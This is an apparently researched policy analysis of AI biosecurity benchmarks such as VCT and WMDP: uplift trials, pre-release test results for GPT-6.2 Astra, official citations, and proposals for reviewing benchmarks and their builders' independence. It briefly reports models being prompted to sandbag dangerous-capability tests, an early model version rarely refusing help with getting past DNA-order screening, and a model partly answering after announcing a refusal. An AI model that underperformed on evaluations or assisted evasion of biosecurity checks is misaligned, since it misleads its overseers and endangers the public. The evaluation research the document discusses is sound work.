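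However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person used in the final attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of 29 is 41%. The reanalysis also found that newer models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written requests better. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models could therefore find a larger effect.

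The 41% may be too high for beginners in general, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. The reply supports the view that AI could help beginners, but it also means that models which outscored most virologists on VCT still gave bad advice on a basic step. If so, the VCT score was a poor guide to how useful those models were, even if SecureBio is right about where AI is heading.

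SecureBio also disputes how much hands-on skill matters. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Simple manual techniques take days with a supervisor or weeks without one, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year.

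The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But few people in either group finished the whole sequence, and most of the students whom Jia and colleagues have in mind had teachers. If an attacker could get by with basic skills, as their argument suggests, VCT may measure something the attacker doesn't need, because it tests expert troubleshooting.

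Others think the studies have focused on the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will make experts dangerous before it makes beginners dangerous, so trials with beginners will give a late warning. METR also wants trials with expert teams, but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

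### Turner's review and a new trial

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, brought this research together in a review released in late August 2026. In his introductory post, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes the review's main subject as what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The review covers benchmarks, uplift trials, the screening of DNA orders, unlearning, training-data filters and developers' safety frameworks. Turner began it as an introduction for new members of a research group, and was still looking for peer reviewers when he released it.

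The review is relevant here mainly because it examines how well benchmark scores predict what people can do, a question that official citations tend to skip. Turner said in the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* that companies, governments and funders base their decisions "largely on benchmark scores" without knowing the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had already reached a similar view of developers' own tests. Its *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which examined eight companies, concluded that public benchmarks were the most common kind of evaluation, that models had quickly reached top scores on them, and that it was uncertain what this meant for real risk.

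Turner's team has a $3.4 million grant to look for an answer. The team plans to recruit about 150 biology students and assign them at random to write or correct laboratory procedures, using either a leading AI model or a web search. Scientists at Signature Science, a contractor where Turner used to work, will then test the procedures in a laboratory without knowing which group wrote them. All the work will use harmless organisms and standard cells.

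This design could separate the effects of bad advice from those of poor lab skills, which the Active Site trial did not do. If professionals carry out every procedure, both groups are equally skilled, so any difference in results must come from the written plan. The study will provide less evidence about whether a beginner could follow the plan alone.

### From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Even an accurate score goes out of date quickly. On 2 December 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gave results for OpenAI's newest flagship model, which came out 19 months after o3.

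| | o3 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2025 | November 2026 |
| VCT score | 43.8% | About 61% |
| Expert score used for comparison | 22.1% | 21.6% |
| Model's score as a share of the experts' | 198% | About 280% |

The well-known 94% figure could hardly show this progress, because it is a percentile rank among virologists and cannot rise above 100% however much the model improves. Officials who want to follow the trend would do better to cite the score itself.

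SecureBio also ran the model on VCT-v2, a new version it designed to resist shortcuts, and the model again scored about 61%. This is some evidence that giveaways like those in WMDP don't explain the high VCT results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher on VCT than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but lower on two of SecureBio's other knowledge tests.

The score leaves out questions that the model refused to answer. A model that refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 49 of the rest right therefore scores 61%, but it would score 49% if refusals counted as wrong answers. The 61% is a better guide to what the model knows, and the 49% to what an ordinary user would get from it. The gap can be large because some models refuse often. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio reported that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two other tests. An official comparing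 two VCT scores needs to know how refusals were counted in each.

SecureBio considered its finding about refusals, which no knowledge benchmark would have revealed, more important than the VCT score. With OpenAI's outer safety filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2% of requests for help in getting past the checks on DNA orders. Previous models had refused all of them. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request.

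OpenAI has meanwhile added different kinds of tests to its own safety work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights several new ones. In one, the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments. In another, it runs weeks of simulated laboratory work without help, though OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. Two experts in pandemic science also tried to get the model to come up with new biological threats, and judged it weak at this. These tests are closer than VCT to the questions officials care about, but outsiders are even less able to check them.

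### What officials have changed

No official body appears to have revised a citation of WMDP, VCT or LAB-Bench in response to this research, largely because most of the documents came out before Active Site published its trial results.

| Document | Date | Benchmarks cited | Findings already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft misuse guidelines | July 2024 and January 2025 | WMDP, then LAB-Bench | Neither |
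| International AI Safety Report, first update | October 2025 | VCT | WMDP shortcuts |
| Pannu's testimony to the House subcommittee | December 2025 | VCT and LAB-Bench | WMDP shortcuts |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | February 2026 | VCT | WMDP shortcuts |
| Congressional Research Service briefing | November 2026 | None | WMDP shortcuts and the laboratory trial |

NIST dropped its WMDP citation seven months before *Deep Ignorance* appeared, so the shortcut finding can't have been the reason. The second International AI Safety Report could not have used the trial by Hong and colleagues, because their paper cites that edition. The report had already described the evidence of real-world help as mixed and called for larger studies, of which the trial is one.

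UK AISI is unusual because its own researchers helped find the shortcuts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published four months later, relied on private open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, which have no answer choices that could hint at the correct answer. UK AISI had been building those tests for some time, so this was probably not a reaction to the finding. Inspect Evals, the collection of tests it helped create, still has no separate test for the corrected set of 868 questions, so a developer who runs its WMDP biology test will still be scored on questions that contain the shortcuts.

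In November 2026, nine months after the Active Site trial's results came out, NIST's AI centre released draft guidance on how to run uplift studies. This is the clearest official move towards better evidence, but it doesn't correct any earlier citation. In Europe, SecureBio's contract still provides for building VCT into the Commission's assessment framework. Under the EU Code of Practice, a company that had used VCT to estimate how much its model helps beginners would now have to consider whether the trial undermines that evaluation enough to require an updated report.

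## Is it a mistake to rely on these benchmarks without such review?

Officials can reasonably cite these benchmarks as evidence without a standards body's approval, as long as they explain what the scores measure. Making a company's legal duties depend on a score is riskier, because a flaw in the test could force the company to add costly safeguards or let it skip necessary ones, so some independent review should come first. Reviewing how builders validate their tests would probably be more useful than approving a particular set of questions, which may soon be too easy for leading models.

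### What formal review would add

Researchers often adopt a benchmark because others already cite it. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, list this among nine problems they found in about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the review gives their own views. One of their examples is ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that became a standard test of computer vision partly because a contest based on it was unexpectedly successful.

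Hazardous-knowledge benchmarks could spread in a similar way. A company might run VCT because its rivals do, an expert report might cite the score, and a legislator might then assume the experts have approved the test. None of them has to check the answer key. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that policymakers need more than citation counts to decide which benchmarks to trust.

Formal review would make someone accountable for that decision. If a company had to delay a release because of a VCT score, it could take its objections to a committee instead of to SecureBio. A regulator could also provide some of this accountability by publishing its reasons for relying on VCT.

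Review would also provide a way to correct errors, which can last for years in a popular benchmark. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed in MMLU, a broad academic test, when it was almost four years old. The error rate for the whole test was about 6.5%, which would not have revealed the problem in virology.

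Critics can find such errors without a formal process, as they did with the giveaway answers in WMDP, but nobody has to act on what they find. Inspect Evals, for example, still runs the original WMDP biology questions. A standards body could issue a correction and tell everyone which version to use.

Another argument for review is that it could stop one group's idea of the threat from becoming everyone's. VCT covers only virology, and it matters most if troubleshooting is a major obstacle for attackers. Some of SecureBio's own staff have argued that basic laboratory skills may be enough. Specialists in toxins or bacteria might choose other tests, and so might someone who thinks the main obstacle is getting the materials. Eriksson and colleagues cite research reporting that a few elite institutions produced the dominant benchmarks in several fields, and that movements such as effective altruism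 increasingly influence AI safety research. A shared outlook is a reason to want reviewers with other priorities, though it doesn't make a test wrong.

A committee would not guarantee that balance. Large AI companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings, while a university virologist may not have the time. The companies could then have the most influence over a test of their own products.

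### Speed, secrecy and scarce experts

Models can improve so quickly that a test becomes outdated before a committee can approve it. A year after VCT came out, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had. Comparing models with experts could therefore no longer show which of the best models was better, although GPT-5.5 scored only 52%.

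Without a committee, SecureBio can introduce a new test as soon as it is ready. It used ReproBAIT, which tests whether a model can rebuild biological AI tools, on GPT-5.6 Sol months before the paper describing the test came out. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model averaged 82% of the original tools' performance. Readers could not tell from that average whether the model had copied known protein structures, as the later paper reports it did.

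The objection that review is too slow is weaker when the review covers methods, because a rule that testers must check for giveaway answers would apply to next year's questions as well as this year's. NIST has chosen a similarly general approach for its planned standard on AI testing. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asks for an appendix on advanced general-purpose models, based on existing practices, many of which it had documented itself. Using these practices would save time, but it would also make the current practices of the Forum's member companies the starting point for a standard that applies to them.

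Secrecy is a stronger objection to reviewing VCT than to reviewing WMDP, whose questions are almost all public. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold data on weapons. Under that approach, an open committee could still review VCT's method.

Reviewers with the right knowledge are also scarce. SecureBio's open-ended testing of GPT-5.5 took three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, about 22 hours. Serving on a committee would leave such people less time to test models, and many of the best qualified have helped to write the benchmarks. But some checks don't need a virologist. Anyone could have noticed that the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions was correct too often. UK AISI reports that France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with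 limited resources to consider first what matters for the decision at hand. On that principle, reviewers should start with any test whose score would change a company's duties.

Officials can drop a benchmark more easily if no rule requires it. NIST stopped citing WMDP after six months by leaving it out of the next draft. But weak benchmarks often stay in use. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to abandon a test that makes their models look good, and that benchmark builders may want to protect their past work.

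A company may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge. Eriksson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities but well on tests of harmless ones. They warn that WMDP could be vulnerable to this. Having a committee approve the questions would not prevent it, so regulators would also have to examine how the company prepared the model and ran the test.

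### How independent is SecureBio?

The case for outside review is stronger if a benchmark's builder has a financial interest in the results. SecureBio does business with the companies it assesses, though it is more independent than a company that tests its own models. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a speech in which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised how AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

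Much of this is public. Mueller and Donoughe describe the licences, the industry grants and the government work, but give no prices. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, lists its grants. SecureBio has announced a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

| Income or work | What is public | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $4 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, awarded in November 2024, and a later multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving | Alarming results may help to raise money |
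| Frontier Model Forum | Several grants, including for research on AI agents | SecureBio tests the members' models |
| Licences | Several leading developers pay to use its evaluations | A developer can stop paying |
| Assessments before release | Some developers cover the costs | The developer decides who gets access |
| Help with safeguards | Lists of dangerous topics, which developers used to filter training data for several leading models | SecureBio may test a model that it helped to make safer |
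| Government work | Contracts with CAISI and for the EU AI Office | SecureBio gains if governments rely on its tests |
| OpenAI Foundation | $17.2 million for detecting outbreaks | The foundation controls a company whose models SecureBio tests |

These incentives don't all favour the same result. A developer would usually prefer a reassuring report, whereas a philanthropist worried about pandemics may give more if the danger looks greater. But both kinds of income give SecureBio a reason to present its benchmarks as important. If VCT became a legal requirement, SecureBio could license it to every company the law covered.

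SecureBio has published principles that address many of these conflicts. It refuses funding that depends on its results, chooses its own methods and controls the text of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio keeps some questions private to check whether models were trained on the ones it shares.

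These principles build on AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum. *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's page for the forum's launch event, describes it as a network of independent evaluation organisations. SecureBio, a member of the forum that helped write AEF-1, reviewed its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against the standard. A review by an outside auditor would be more convincing.

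SecureBio promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding for the work. Its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment thanks OpenAI for the opportunity but does not mention payment, so a reader would have to check the full technical report. A line at the top of each summary saying whether the work was funded would fix this.

SecureBio has published findings that developers probably didn't welcome. It reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then gave part of the answer, and that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. These reports are evidence that a fee doesn't buy a favourable assessment. They don't rule out subtler effects, such as milder wording or a decision not to investigate something.

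Access may matter more than money. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week. SecureBio says it delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after receiving the model, and its final report four days before the public release. An evaluator that angered a developer might get less time with the next model, or none. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that outside assessments can add independence "in appropriate contexts", which leaves developers to decide which contexts are appropriate.

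The OpenAI Foundation's grant pays for detecting new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio says that the money can't go to its AI team, which has separate leadership and budgets, and that the grant doesn't restrict what anyone there may publish. This makes direct pressure less likely, but the two teams still belong to one organisation, which may not want to offend a donor whose grant was more than four times the size of Open Philanthropy's three-year grant.

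An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pool money in an assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum making the first contribution. Evaluators would then depend less on any single company. But the industry would still pay for their work, and the fund alone would not guarantee them access to models.

### Would government tests solve the problem?

A government could pay for its own tests so that evaluators would not need the developers' money, but it might still hire the same builder. SecureBio describes its work for the EU AI Office as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after the one from CAISI. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI lists separate biology evaluations by SecureBio and CAISI. How far an official can treat these as two independent opinions depends on who wrote the questions and designed the methods.

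Classified tests could be more realistic, but mistakes in them would be harder to find. If a classified test had giveaway answers, as WMDP does, few people could look for them, and anyone who found them might not be allowed to publish the finding. Governments also have their own interests, such as helping a national industry or defending a security programme's budget. A classified test would therefore need reviewers who have security clearance but don't work for the agency that wrote it.

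### Proposals between formal review and none

One proposal is to standardise what developers report about a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. A developer would have to describe the threat the test concerns, the scoring, the model's settings and the human experts used for comparison. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it only partly meets.

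For full credit, a developer must also state which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score means only that the developer should test further. A developer that commits to such a threshold in advance can't as easily reinterpret an awkward result.

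If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This would suit VCT well. But STREAM covers only how a test is reported, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet the criteria even if the test was badly flawed. They call STREAM a standard, but it was written by eight researchers, two of them at SecureBio, rather than by a standards body. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three developers' reports that predate its publication.

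Eriksson and colleagues want standard methods for judging whether a benchmark is trustworthy, though not necessarily standard benchmarks. A reviewer might check whether models can pick the right answers without seeing the questions, and whether high scores predict success in a laboratory. WMDP's biology questions would do badly on the first check. VCT would have more trouble with the second, given the results of the beginners' trial.

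Some experts have started working on such methods privately. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a group whose members evaluate models in China, the EU, the UK and the US. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, runs the group with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and SecureBio provides technical input. The members plan to study whether proxy tasks measure the intended abilities and how benchmark scores relate to uplift studies. They also plan to write a shared reporting template.

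NTI invites the members, does not publish their names and lets them discuss only public information. These rules make it easier for experts from rival countries to talk, but they prevent the group from inspecting VCT's restricted questions. The group also will not certify any evaluation. A confidential review of VCT would need a panel that could see the questions and had no financial ties to SecureBio. The panel should also publish a summary of its findings, so that officials who can't see the questions know what it checked.

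San Joaquin and colleagues propose a process for retiring benchmarks. The EU AI Office would regularly review tests of dangerous capabilities and list those that developers should stop using, in whole or in part. Reasons for retirement would include wrong answers, leaked questions and scores too close to the maximum. The Office would explain each decision, suggest alternatives where they exist and hear appeals. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their model cards. WMDP's biology section would be a good candidate for partial retirement, since a corrected set of questions already exists.

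A fixed expiry date would be simpler than the case-by-case approach of San Joaquin and colleagues. If a citation lapsed after a year unless officials renewed it, someone would have to look at the test again. But a serious flaw might be found just after a renewal, and a good test might lapse because nobody had time to renew it. The case-by-case approach avoids both problems but takes more work, and San Joaquin and colleagues don't say how high scores must be before a test is too easy.

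Officials could also rely on several tests instead of one, which helps most if the tests have different weaknesses. If two tests each miss one dangerous model in five and their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous model in 25 will get past both. If the tests share a flaw, they could miss the same models, and the second test would add nothing.

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with knowledge benchmarks, tasks for AI agents, a refusal test and questioning by virologists. These tests cover more abilities than VCT alone, but SecureBio built or helped to build all of the benchmarks. An official who already has a VCT score would probably learn more from a laboratory trial, or from UK AISI's private questions, than from another SecureBio question set.
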